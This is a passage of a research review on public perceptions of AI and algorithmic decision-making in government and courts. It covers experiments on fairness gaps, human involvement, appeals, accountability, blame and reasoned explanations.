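Replacing the judge with AI reduces perceived fairness more clearly. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that people see proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than those before a human judge, in cases about a consumer refund, bail and a prison sentence. A hearing and more understandable decisions can narrow this "human-AI fairness gap".

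They attribute the gap mainly to beliefs about how accurate the outcome is and how thoroughly the judge considers the case. This seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, who found that accuracy explained almost none of the objection to an algorithm deciding alone. The difference may come from the text their participants read, which said the algorithm would conduct "an in-depth analysis of the case material", the same words it used for the human. Those participants had less reason to think the algorithm would be superficial, whereas people who imagine a robot judge may picture one that barely considers the evidence. But thoroughness does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the algorithm alone still scored 0.25 points below the human when both were described this way.

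Yalcin, Themeli, Stamhuis and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms*, asked about trust rather than fairness. Their two experiments had 1,822 participants and used divorce cases. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. If a government automated its courts to clear a backlog, the backlog might therefore shrink partly because fewer people brought cases, so its size would be a poor measure of success.

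Trust in the algorithmic judge was especially low when the case was emotionally complex, but technical complexity did not have the same effect. This helps to interpret Nagtegaal's results, because a performance evaluation is complex in both ways. The manager has to weigh many kinds of evidence and understand the person. According to Université Laval's summary, Nagtegaal's experiments did not separate the technical side of complexity from the value judgements involved. The divorce experiments suggest that people may be willing to leave a difficult calculation to an algorithm, but want a human when the decision requires understanding what someone is going through.

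## When people accept less human involvement

People are more willing to accept less human involvement when a task is routine, when they distrust the official who would otherwise decide, or when a system makes few mistakes and allows appeals. These conditions often occur together, so it is hard to tell which one matters. For example, a city that replaces a traffic officer with a red-light camera automates a simple rule, takes a police officer off the street and installs a device that drivers may expect to be accurate. The most useful experiments change one condition and hold the others constant.

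### Visas and parking permits in the UK

In *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) compared how much people value human involvement with how much they value a system's other features. They ran a conjoint experiment from 19 to 23 December 2019 with 2,143 members of an online panel whose make-up mirrored the UK's 2011 census.

Respondents chose between two systems for processing permits, five times for each task. In the first task, the Home Office was deciding who could have a visa to work in Britain for more than six months. In the second, local government was issuing parking permits to residents, and respondents read one of two versions, chosen at random. In one version, permits depended on location and local government had "limited discretion". In the other, permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, and local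 government had "a large amount of discretion".

Every system used an algorithm, so respondents could not choose to have a human decide alone. An administrator always processed the application, but the descriptions ranged from 25% to "100% of the decision made by the computer algorithm". As in the UK research on AI's weight, the percentages do not show whether the human or the algorithm would have the final say if they disagreed. Even the 100% version does not quite describe an algorithm deciding alone, because respondents could have imagined the administrator stopping an obvious mistake.

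The table shows how much each feature changed the probability that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Feature | Work visas | Parking, limited discretion | Parking, wide discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human makes 25% of the decision, not 0% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Human makes 50%, not 0% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human makes 75%, not 0% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Accuracy of 90%, not 80% | +8 | +7 | +4 |
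| Accuracy of 99%, not 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Cost of £100, not £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Cost of £1,000, not £10 | −20 | Not tested | Not tested |
| No appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No public information about the algorithm | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Private developer, not the Home Office | −5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Personal data not shared | Not tested | +7 | +8 |

More human input usually increased support, but not by much. For visas, raising the human share of the decision from zero to 75% increased support by 4 points, half as much as raising accuracy from 80% to 90%. The right to appeal increased it by 9 points. So on average, people would prefer a fully automated visa system with appeals over one without appeals in which a human had 75% of the decision.

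Respondents also rated each system's fairness, and human input affected those ratings even less. The only significant effect was a small one, for the 75% share in the visa task.

The size of each effect depends partly on the range of values Horvath and colleagues chose. In the visa task, cost could rise a hundredfold, while human involvement went no higher than 75%. If accuracy had varied only between 95% and 96%, its effect would probably have been much smaller.

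Stating the accuracy may also weaken one of the main reasons for wanting a human involved. In the American experiment on policing, schools and refugees, people liked high human involvement largely because they expected it to make decisions more accurate. In the example screen from the visa task, the row's label mentions the computer algorithm's accuracy rate, but the entries give only the percentage of correct decisions. Anyone who missed the label and read the figure as the accuracy of the whole system would have had no reason to think a human could improve it. If many people read it that way, the 4 points mostly measure what they value in a human besides catching mistakes.

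The preference for humans in the visa task came mainly from people who would rather deal with an administrator than use an app. They chose systems with no human share 47% of the time and systems with a 75% human share 54% of the time. People who preferred apps did not consistently favour more or less human involvement. Respondents' ability to recognise examples of AI made no significant difference.

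### The exception for officials with wide discretion

When officials had wide discretion over parking permits, people liked 25% human involvement best. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a preference for capping human involvement.

The evidence for a cap on the human share is weaker than it may seem. On a rough calculation, the margin of error for each human share in this task is about 3 points. The 4-point gain from adding a 25% human share is probably real, although the article reports it as significant only at the 10% level. The 3-point drop between a 25% and a 75% share is borderline. People also showed no clear preference between the algorithm alone and systems in which a human made at least half the decision.

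Still, more human input brought surprisingly little benefit here. Deciding on a permit that depends on caring responsibilities seems to require someone who can understand a family's circumstances, as people wanted from a judge in an emotionally complex divorce. But an official with the discretion to be understanding can also favour a neighbour, and respondents may have seen the algorithm as a limit on that discretion.

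Horvath and colleagues did not ask people for their reasons, and the two parking versions differed in more than discretion, since one awarded permits by location and the other by need. Some respondents may have doubted that a council officer should ask about their care for a sick parent. An experiment could isolate the effect of discretion by giving officials wide or narrow discretion over the same kind of permit.

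### Can a human make up for a system's faults?

Governments often offer human involvement as a safeguard, which suggests that it should matter most when a system has flaws. Horvath and colleagues tested this by checking whether people objected less to flaws such as low accuracy, high cost or the lack of a way to appeal when humans had a larger share in the decision.

The human share of the decision barely changed how people responded to other features, such as cost. Of 66 combinations in the published results, only five were significant even at the 10% level, and chance would produce six or seven. The clearest exception concerned parking permits with limited discretion, where a 75% human share reduced the penalty for a £100 cost by about 7 points. Perhaps people will pay more for a permit if a person spends time on it, but with so many combinations this result could easily be due to chance.

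The experiment could have missed modest effects. In the visa task, each human share seemed to be worth 3 or 4 points more when applicants could not appeal, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That would make sense if people saw an appeal as a partial substitute for a human in the original decision, since either lets a person correct a mistake. But the parking tasks showed no such pattern.

An appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, so it does not give a human the final say. Someone who loses a parking permit, for example, may have to park streets away until the appeal succeeds. The effect of appeals therefore suggests that people can be fairly tolerant of an algorithm's decision if a person can reverse it later, at least when the harm in the meantime is bearable.

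Haim and Yogev (2025), in *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, found that human involvement mattered more. They showed 1,213 American adults five proposals each for using an algorithm in a government programme, varying nine features at random. People judged whether each proposal was acceptable, fair and efficient.

The policy area mattered most to how acceptable and fair people found an algorithm, and accuracy mattered most to how efficient they found it. People also found algorithms more acceptable if those affected would get notice, an explanation and the chance of a hearing, and if a human would be involved in the decision. Haim and Yogev conclude that human supervision is one of the main things governments need for public support.

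The British and American results are easier to reconcile than they look. The UK respondents always compared two systems for the same service, so their answers could not be affected by the type of service, which was the strongest influence on the Americans. The word "supervision" also suggests that a human can step in, which a percentage does not. The other features that the Americans valued, such as hearings, resemble the appeals that mattered so much in the UK. In both countries, people wanted anyone judged by an algorithm to be able to respond to its judgment.

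Good performance can also outweigh safeguards unrelated to who decides. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement in citizens' perception* reports two conjoint studies of algorithms in policing and health care, with more than 3,000 participants in representative German samples. Participants would give up transparency and the involvement of affected groups in an algorithm's design for small gains in effectiveness. The studies don't show whether people would give up an official's final say for similarly small gains, because the involvement they tested ends before the system makes any decisions.

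Experiments like these may overstate how much performance matters in practice. A respondent who sees "99%" in a table has no reason to doubt it, but a visa applicant rarely knows how often the system is right and has to rely on what the government says. Even in experiments, performance is not all that matters to people. In Wang's study of American judges, they still disapproved of an algorithm that was only as accurate as the alternatives.

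### Routine and complex office work

In their November 2024 survey of the UK and Japan, Pickering and colleagues also asked people how much they supported AI performing "simple routine tasks" and "complex tasks" in public administration. The analysis includes 987 British and 2,157 Japanese respondents. The table also includes the survey's results for AI in parliament, which come from slightly different subsets of the respondents. All ratings run from 1 to 5.

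| Use of AI | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Performing simple routine tasks in public administration | 2.72 | 3.08 |
| Performing complex tasks in public administration | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Taking decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

Support for AI was 0.49 points lower for complex tasks than for routine ones in the UK, and 0.33 points lower in Japan. It was above the midpoint of the scale only for routine tasks in Japan.

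People in both countries gave slightly more support to AI performing complex administrative tasks than to AI helping members of parliament. Where a government uses AI can therefore matter at least as much as how much authority the AI has. A study comparing advice in parliament with complex work in a tax office could find more support for the tax office AI, even though it does more of the work itself.

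The same divide between administration and political decisions appears when British graduates are compared with non-graduates. Allowing for age, gender, trust, ideology and willingness to take risks, graduates rated AI 0.45 points higher for routine administration and 0.30 points higher for complex administration. They were no keener than non-graduates on AI that takes politicians' decisions.

The questions included no examples or information about whether an official would check the work. One person might have thought of complex tasks as difficult calculations and another as deciding whether a parent is fit to keep a child. If some people assumed that a human would supervise complex work but not routine work, the ratings would understate the difference in their attitudes to fully automating each. Pickering and colleagues also cite an experiment by Ingrams and colleagues in which people were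 not necessarily more opposed to AI in complex tasks than in simple ones.

The survey did not offer people a human alternative, so these results don't show that they prefer an algorithm to a human for routine work. In a study of 329 participants, Gesk and Leyer (2022) reported that people favoured AI over a human for general public services. People might choose AI because they expect it to be quicker, rather than because they distrust officials. An official has little opportunity to treat anyone badly when a service is much the same for everyone.

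People can accept less human involvement both because a decision is routine and because they distrust the person who would make it. The public employees in Nagtegaal's study preferred an algorithm for simple decisions such as expense allowances, and also described managers as biased. It is unclear from their answers whether they would have been happy with a manager they considered fair.

### When the human is a police officer

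Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, isolated the effect of distrust by varying the race of the police officers while keeping the automated option the same. In December 2019, they recruited 116 Black and 278 white Americans through Mechanical Turk. Everyone read an invented news story about a city considering whether to post police at a dangerous junction or install a red-light camera. The story's picture was randomly assigned to show either two Black officers or two white officers.

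An earlier outline of the research, *Humans or Machines*, describes an officer who is on duty 24 hours a day and costs the same as the camera. If the final version kept that detail, people could not have chosen the camera to save money.

Black respondents rated the camera more favourably relative to the police when the officers were white. Université Laval's *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée* reports that 59% of Black respondents preferred the camera when the officers were white, and 43% when they were Black. In a second comparison, which Laval describes as covering both fairness and personal preference, the shares were 69% and 45%. White respondents' answers did not differ significantly by the officers' race.

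The groups are small. If about 58 Black respondents saw each picture, the margin of error on each gap is about 18 points, so the 24-point gap is reasonably clear but the 16-point gap could more easily be chance. The design still isolates the cause, because the camera would catch the same drivers whichever picture people saw. Its greater appeal must therefore have come from how people viewed the officers.

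The camera would also remove the encounter with the police, and with it the chance of a car search, although it could still issue unfair fines. Among Black respondents who saw white officers, 36% put the chance of a search among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers.

*Black and Blue* (2023), an experiment on speeding decisions, offers some support for this explanation. Black and white participants chose different speeds, and differences in how much money they expected to lose could not explain why. One possible reason is that Black participants expected an encounter with the police to be worse for them in ways unrelated to money. The gap was largest for police departments that did not reflect the population, where white participants appeared to expect the least non-financial harm.

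An algorithm that tells officers whom to stop would not remove this burden. In the policing part of Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiment, the algorithm could decide which area to search, but police would still search the people in it. This may help explain why the algorithm did no better than the officer. Distrust of the police can lead people to want a machine to replace officers, but not necessarily to direct them.

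### Who else prefers the machine?

Arguments about police bias can increase support for traffic cameras, and not only among the people most at risk from that bias. *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated traffic enforcement?* reports an experiment with a representative sample of Americans, some of whom read that cameras could reduce racial bias. Reading this raised the odds of supporting cameras by a factor of 1.88 (95% interval 1.11 to 3.18). If half of a group supported cameras to begin with, support would rise to about 65% (95% interval 53% to 76%).

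Planetizen's *Don't Wokewash the Status Quo* breaks the results down by race:

| Respondents | Support without the argument about bias | Support with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 68% | 86% |
| Hispanic | 64% | 88% |
| White | 49% | 66% |

White respondents became more supportive too, even though the officers' race had made no detectable difference to white respondents in the red-light experiment. The two results are compatible, because a text that explains bias can make a white driver think of it even if a photograph of white officers does not. The text also gives people a socially approved reason to say yes, so some of the increase may disappear once they receive a ticket.

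Outside policing, AI has less of an advantage. In *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022) asked Americans to choose between an official and an AI reviewer to check welfare applications, and randomly varied the reviewer's characteristics, including race, gender and years of training. Participants generally preferred officials from racial minorities to AI, especially when the participants belonged to a minority themselves.

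When Black participants could not have a Black official, they had no clear preference between AI and the officials on offer. The lack of an official of their own race removed their preference for a human but did not make them prefer AI. Gaozhao and colleagues deliberately chose a low-stakes decision, a welfare review, in which race would be less prominent than in policing.

Participants also thought AI would be more efficient than officials but worse at applying equity. Even people with good reason to worry about an official's prejudice did not assume software would be fairer.

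General distrust of government does not push people towards algorithms either. Pickering and colleagues found that people in the UK and Japan who trusted the government more were also more supportive of AI in administration. In the UK, each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale went with 0.13 points more support for routine uses and 0.10 for complex ones. The Japanese figures were 0.08 and 0.09. The links weakened when Pickering and colleagues controlled for attitudes to AI, and the one for complex uses in the UK was no longer significant, but none turned negative.

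This is less puzzling if people think about who controls the algorithm. A camera lets a driver avoid a particular officer they fear, but a citizen who distrusts the whole government is still subject to it when it buys, programs and runs the software. The same distinction may explain why political disaffection was such a weak predictor of support for replacing politicians in König's German survey.

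### Does working for an algorithm change people's minds?

People may object to algorithms because they have little experience of them. If so, opposition should fade as more people deal with automated decisions at work, at the bank or in government offices. In Switzerland, acceptance instead fell after the release of ChatGPT, but many other things changed between the two surveys.

A field experiment tested the effect of experience more directly by giving American workers a human or an algorithmic boss. In February 2023, researchers recruited workers on Mechanical Turk and asked for their views on social issues, including government use of algorithms. They then offered further work, in which each person would either sort short texts for $1 or rate comments for $3. They described the better-paid job as suited to people good at "seeing the bigger picture".

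A few days later, the workers were told that either an algorithm or a named member of staff, such as Danielle, had assigned them to a job. The researchers had actually assigned the jobs at random, and the work was the same whatever the job's title. After another four to seven days, the researchers, posing as a different employer, asked the workers about using algorithms *instead of* human decision-makers in areas such as food stamps, visas, parole and police patrols. Of the 2,375 workers invited, 1,502 completed this survey.

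Having an algorithmic boss made no detectable difference to their views on government, whether the algorithm had given them the job they wanted or turned them down.

More than 73% of the workers with an algorithmic boss correctly identified it afterwards, and some complained that it could not predict how they would perform. They were less satisfied with their assignment than workers with a human boss and put less effort into the task. The experience changed their behaviour towards the employer but not their views on public policy.

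Only $2 was at stake, though, and the employer was private. A family that loses its food stamps because of a faulty algorithm would have a far more relevant experience and would probably react more strongly. The researchers suggest that people may draw lessons only for similar uses, so a bad experience with hiring software might turn someone against algorithms in government hiring but not in street lighting.

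### What reading about AI changed

The same experiment found that information could change attitudes, although experience had not. Each worker rated comments about either AI or fashion. Those assigned to AI read eight comments, either seven positive and one negative or seven negative and one positive.

Reading mainly about benefits made workers more supportive of government algorithms several days later, even if they had initially been sceptical. The change was largest for some decisions about where to direct resources. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read about AI's benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction. Those who had read about its risks were 8 points less likely.

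When the researchers also asked which comment was the most persuasive, 26% of workers who had read mainly positive comments chose one about AI's accuracy. Only 7% chose a comment that AI may be more consistent than people who are tired or emotional, and 6% chose one about people being swayed by irrelevant things such as their mood. These workers found good performance a better argument for algorithms than general human failings. This is compatible with the red-light experiment, because an armed official who might search your car is much more alarming than a tired one.

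A set of favourable comments, including one about accuracy, did little to raise support for using algorithms in decisions to punish individuals, such as whether to grant parole. Support had been lowest for these decisions from the start.

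## Why people want a human to decide

Better software would not remove every objection to letting an algorithm decide alone. People might prefer a human for four reasons, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Explanation | What a human adds | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Answerability | Someone who has to explain the decision and can face consequences for it | People mind an algorithm less if a known official answers for it, especially when the decision costs them something |
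| Control | Someone who can stop or reverse the decision | People value a way to stop or appeal a decision even when the algorithm performs well |
| Catching errors | Someone who notices mistakes and unusual cases | The preference shrinks as the algorithm improves, and a careful check is worth more than a glance |
| Being heard | Someone who listens and gives reasons | A hearing or an explanation is worth more from a person than from a machine |

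One phone call can satisfy all four wishes. Suppose a school's algorithm rejects a girl because she lives five kilometres away, although her family is about to move next door. Her father calls the admissions officer, who listens, notices the problem, changes the result and signs a new letter. If the father later says he is glad a human was involved, his comment doesn't show which of these actions he valued.

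Interviews show the reasons people give, but people may mention whatever comes to mind first or sounds most respectable. Surveys can find attitudes that go with a preference for human decisions. In König's German survey, for example, people with a more liberal view of democracy, which includes citizens' right to contest decisions, were less willing to let AI replace politicians. That fits the control explanation, but it doesn't show that one attitude causes the other. An experiment can show a cause if it adds or removes only one of the things a human offers, but few manage to do this cleanly.

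### The reasons people give

Schmager, Grøder and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring citizens’ stances on AI in public services*, interviewed 20 people in Norway in 2022 about a prototype service that predicts how long someone will be on sick leave. The AI advises a case handler, who decides what to do. Only one participant refused to let the service use AI in their case.

Participants found the case handler reassuring for several reasons. One feared that full automation would mean "too little discretion". Another asked, "Where should I complain to?" A third said that the AI's rating might be incorrect, but "with a person, you can explain what is wrong". This last remark fits three of the explanations equally well, because it involves a mistake, a listener and the hope of a different result.

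Two participants wanted to take humans out of the process to make it more impartial. One of them suspected that people who are "very pushy and begging" get more out of officials than people who ask for little. The study covered 20 people in a country with high trust in government. The prototype also included a chart that highlighted the case handler's role, which may have prompted participants to mention that role.

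For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues ran workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the UK and the US in November and December 2019. Most of the researchers worked for Google or the market research firm Ipsos. After an introduction to AI, participants discussed its use in stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement, so only part of the discussion concerned government.

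Participants thought AI was fast and consistent. They had mixed views of both humans and AI on accuracy, explaining decisions and letting people challenge them. They thought only humans were good at negotiating, making subjective judgements and providing a "human touch".

Woodruff and colleagues use the term *negotiability* for the chance to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the official criteria. A British participant who worked in social housing was happy for a chatbot to tell tenants how to pay their rent, but wanted a human to deal with anyone who began, "I can't pay my rent because". An American gave the example of a family with huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree.

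People who ask for an exception are not necessarily pointing out a mistake. The rules may have worked as intended, and a more accurate algorithm would only apply them more reliably. The explanation that people want a human to catch errors therefore combines two wishes, one for fewer mistakes and one for exceptions, and better software can more easily satisfy the first. Some workshop participants saw human inconsistency as an advantage, because a second official might say yes after the first had said no. The Norwegian who complained about pushy applicants objected to much the same flexibility.

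### Someone who has to answer for the decision

An official is accountable if they must explain a decision to someone who can judge it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*, varied both sides of this relationship in an experiment with 978 people in China.

Participants imagined they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI system calculated the amount, and staff at the Social Security Bureau confirmed it. A group of political leaders, experts or citizens oversaw the process. The AI system, its developers or the staff who operated it had to answer to this group. Each participant read three of the nine combinations and rated their acceptance, trust and sense of fairness from 1 to 7.

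All three ratings were highest when the staff were accountable and lowest when the AI was. They were also highest when citizens supervised the process and lowest when experts did. Wang and colleagues had expected higher ratings for supervision by experts than by citizens. They suggest that people in China may see experts as close to the government and, like the government, more concerned with efficiency than with ethical risks.

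The differences were very small. For trust, the gap between staff and developers was about 0.15 standard deviations, and the gap between citizens and experts was 0.13. Trust was only 0.03 higher for humans as a group than for the AI. The sample was also unusual. Participants were about 30 years old on average and had to report a basic understanding of AI. The sample of 978 excludes about two in five of the people recruited, who failed a check on attention or speed.

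The design is still useful because staff confirmed the payment in every version. The differences must therefore come from who was accountable for the decision and to whom. People apparently care about this even when a human already approves the result. But someone was accountable in every version, and the AI never decided alone, so the results don't show how much people want a human to decide because they want someone to be accountable.

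Nothing went wrong in the story, and Wang and colleagues expect that an error would have produced larger effects. *Holding AI Accountable Like Herding Cats* supports this expectation with three survey experiments involving 1,135 people in China. Accountability mattered most when people lost out from an AI decision, while effectiveness mattered more when they gained. The answerability explanation predicts this, although people who lose out also have more reason to want a decision reversed.

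### Who gets the blame

If people want a human to decide so that someone is responsible, an algorithm that dilutes the official's responsibility should worry them. Legal scholars and ethicists have feared that officials could hide behind an algorithm's recommendation. They have also feared that officials would follow bad recommendations, because people would blame an official more for a mistake made after ignoring the algorithm.

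*The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested both fears in the US. All participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The driver then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a scale from 1 to 10.

The first experiment combined 923 people surveyed in June 2021 with a second sample of 1,842. In it, a judge chose between probation and prison for a driver, either alone or with advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. When there was advice, the judge granted probation, either following a recommendation to do so or overruling a recommendation of prison.

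People blamed the judge more for following the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overruling it (by about 6%) than for deciding alone. Advice from the probation officer had similar effects. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

The second experiment, with 1,423 people in March 2022, compared a judge who decided alone with one who followed or overruled an algorithm. Neither following nor overruling the algorithm made a significant difference to how much the judge was blamed. The increases in blame in the first experiment were small and may not be reliable, but neither experiment found evidence that following an algorithm protects a judge from blame.

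Ozer and colleagues linked about two thirds of the small effect of following the algorithm in their second experiment to a belief that the judge should have relied more on their own judgement. This indirect effect was only 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.007 to 0.030), and they warn that it is not very robust. Participants also knew that somebody had died, which may have made it easier to say that the judge should have thought harder.

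Among people who read that the judge had overruled the algorithm, those who trusted experts most blamed the judge about 33% more than those who trusted them least. Apparently, some people thought the judge was wrong to ignore good advice, while others thought a judge was entitled to ignore it. Neither group would necessarily want a human who simply approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

The judge had the final say throughout, so these experiments can't show whether people would hold anyone responsible if an algorithm passed sentence alone. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered Dutch experiment with 2,483 people, comes closer to testing this. Participants held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human. They held the organisations more responsible when the algorithm was developed in-house than when it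 was developed externally.

If people hold the agency responsible whether a human or an algorithm decides, wanting someone to blame cannot fully explain why they want a human to decide. They might still want a particular person they can question, because blaming a welfare office does not tell someone why their payment has stopped.

### Someone who can stop it

People can feel they have lost control even when AI seems to improve a public service. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) report a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the UK. Participants came from Prolific and resembled the population in sex, age and political affiliation. Each person read about tax returns, welfare applications and bail.

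In the human version, officials or judges did the work. In the AI version, a system checked tax returns, processed welfare applications or scored defendants' risk, and the text described the system's benefits. Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

Average trust in government rose from 3.21 with human handling to 3.71 with AI. But the feeling of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50 (95% interval for the increase, 0.24 to 0.48). That feeling rose by 0.43 points for bail, 0.35 for tax and 0.23 for welfare, though the welfare increase just missed statistical significance.

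The texts described AI far more favourably than humans. In them, tax officials made mistakes because their work was tedious, welfare applications often took four to six weeks, and judges were tired and biased, while the AI was quick and consistent. Trust might have risen just as much if readers had been promised more staff and shorter queues. One of the two trust questions was even about whether the government could make "quick and good decisions", which is largely what readers of the AI text had been promised.

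People felt less in control even though the system was described favourably, which makes the finding more convincing. If they only wanted a human to catch errors, a system that seemed to make fewer errors should not have left them feeling less in control.

It is less clear what kind of control they missed. One question was whether "anonymous forces beyond my control" made decisions that affected the respondent's life. Someone could agree because nobody can stop the decision or because nobody is named as responsible for it, so the question mixes control with accountability. The texts also gave little detail about who had the final say. They described the AI as the first to check a tax return or assess a defendant, so an official could still have decided afterwards. People may therefore feel some loss of control even when AI only advises.

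Wuttke and colleagues did not test whether this feeling makes people want a human to decide. In the UK visa experiment, a right to appeal raised support more than a large human share in the decision did, which is better evidence that people value a way to reverse decisions.

Some workshop participants put control ahead of accuracy. One American preferred a system that was right only 75% of the time, because people would trust it less and would not treat its results as evidence. Others worried about being among the 5% of people a very accurate system gets wrong and having no way to argue. A German participant compared this to poker, where "Even with the best hand, you can always lose". For these participants, greater accuracy might make things worse, because an official would be less willing to believe the system had made a mistake.

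### Someone to catch mistakes

In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's American experiment, beliefs about accuracy explained much of the appeal of a careful human check, but almost none of the objection to an algorithm deciding alone. Another way to test whether such beliefs explain the preference for a human is to make the check so brief that it can hardly catch any errors.

Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with a total of 7,651 participants in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. Participants judged sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final authority. The human review was either thorough or brief, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, an announcement of a talk by Langenbach on the research.

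People rated an algorithm deciding alone as less fair than a human judge. Adding a judge with final authority eliminated this gap, even when the judge did very little checking. This weakens the idea that people mainly want someone to catch mistakes, because a judge who barely looks at a case will miss most of them. The result better fits a desire for control or answerability, since a judge with final authority can still overrule the algorithm and people know whom to hold responsible.

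However, participants might have assumed that even a quick look would catch an absurd result. Involving a human closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among others. Perhaps a brief check is more reassuring to people who trust the judge.

In the earlier American experiment, people still found it fairer when an official analysed every case instead of only some. Both findings could hold if even slight human involvement can make an algorithm's decision seem as fair as a human's, and careful checking makes it seem fairer still. Catching errors would then explain why careful checking adds to perceived fairness better than it explains why people object to an algorithm deciding alone.

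A human may be more valuable when cases differ in ways that rules do not anticipate. *Algorithmic governance* reports experiments on child protection with 3,245 Finnish citizens and 842 senior public administrators. Human discretion and transparency about the algorithm each made decisions seem more legitimate. But the effect of discretion could come from any of several things it allows a social worker to do, such as spotting an unusual circumstance, listening to the parents or refusing to act on the algorithm's result.

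### Someone who listens

In their 2022 article on human and AI judges, *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen and colleagues studied American participants. They varied whether the person before the court had a hearing and whether the judge's decision was easy to understand.

A hearing made the process seem fairer whether the judge was a human or a machine, so being heard seems to matter even when no human is listening.

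People rated an AI court that held a hearing about as fair as a human court that did not, so the hearing made up for the whole gap in perceived fairness. An AI decision that was easier to understand than the human's also closed the gap. But human courts also get higher ratings when they hold hearings and explain their decisions clearly. A hearing before an AI judge would therefore close the gap in a small dispute that a human would settle on paper, but not necessarily in a criminal trial where the defendant already has a hearing.

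In an exploratory analysis, beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the preference for human judges than beliefs about whether the litigant had a voice or the judge understood the litigant's position. This suggests that people may value a hearing partly because it helps the judge get the facts right.

Workshop participants, by contrast, described AI as lacking empathy, and a Finnish participant wanted "someone who explains it empathically". Both findings could be right, because people may miss the warmth of a human and still judge fairness mostly by whether the court reaches the right result.

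### Reasons without a person behind them

A machine can give an explanation as easily as an official can. In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) used this to separate the effect of reasons from the effect of who gives them. Their 4,250 participants matched the German population aged 18 to 69 on age, gender and education. The responses date from no later than May 2024, when the discussion paper was issued.

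Every participant read about three requests. An Afghan asylum seeker in Cologne wanted to move to a centre in Hamburg to be near his sister. A mother wanted a place for her daughter at a bilingual daycare centre within walking distance. A graduate in business psychology applied for a master's degree in psychology. Participants then read the authorities' decisions.

In the human version, an official had signed the decision. In the automated version, a sentence stated that the decision was entirely automated, and there was no signature. Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons. In the daycare case, the mother's letter gave one of the following:

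- **No reason:** only the refusal.
- **An empty reason:** the authority had followed the "applicable regulations".
- **A general rule:** places depend on the capacity of the daycare centres that parents choose.
- **A cause:** the same rule, plus the fact that the centres she had chosen were full.
- **An alternative:** the same rule, plus the fact that she could have received an offer if she had considered centres further away.

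Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and Henning and Langenbach averaged the two ratings. The gaps below come from their statistical model, which adjusts for age, gender, education and parenthood. The percentages are calculated from those gaps.

| Reason given | Human advantage over automation | Share of the original gap closed |
|---|---|---|
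| None | 0.58 | – |
| Empty reason | 0.68 | None |
| General rule | 0.44 | 23% |
| Cause in this case | 0.19 | 68% |
| Alternative in this case | 0.21 | 63% |

Reasons about the individual case therefore closed roughly two thirds of the gap. The changes for the empty reason and the general rule were small enough to be due to chance.

Giving reasons also made human decisions seem fairer, but it had a larger effect on automated ones. Citing a specific cause raised the fairness rating of human decisions by 0.82 points and of automated decisions by 1.21. In this experiment, a good explanation mattered more than whether a human had made the decision, since an automated decision with a specific cause scored about 0.64 points higher than a human decision with no reason.

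With individual reasons, the remaining gap was 0.06 to 0.08 points in the university case and 0.18 to 0.22 in the asylum case, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Henning and Langenbach describe the gap as effectively closed in both cases. That is convincing for the university case, but the margin of error in the asylum case is about 0.25 points, so a gap of 0.4 would still be plausible. In the daycare case, a clear gap of 0.26 to 0.36 points remained.

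The type of individual reason made no difference overall, but in the daycare case people preferred the letter that gave the cause to the one that gave the alternative. The letter with the alternative implied that the mother should have chosen somewhere further away, and some readers may have felt that it blamed her for wanting a place near home.

People also seemed more willing to accept a vague reason from a human. For automated decisions, a general rule scored higher than an empty reference to regulations, but for human decisions there was no significant difference. People may assume that a human who signs a decision had proper reasons, but want the reasons for an automated decision to be stated.

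Henning and Langenbach point out that German administrative law requires authorities to give reasons for many decisions but allows exceptions when the decision is automated. An agency that uses an exception to avoid giving reasons saves some work but gives up its best chance of making automation seem fair.

Real systems may not be able to give such neat explanations. The cases in the experiment depended on a few clear criteria, whereas a machine-learning system may combine hundreds of factors without identifying a cause. There may also be many changes that would have altered the result, and the agency has to choose which to mention. Applicants would probably take little comfort from hearing about a change they cannot make, such as being ten years younger.

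### Which explanations the evidence separates

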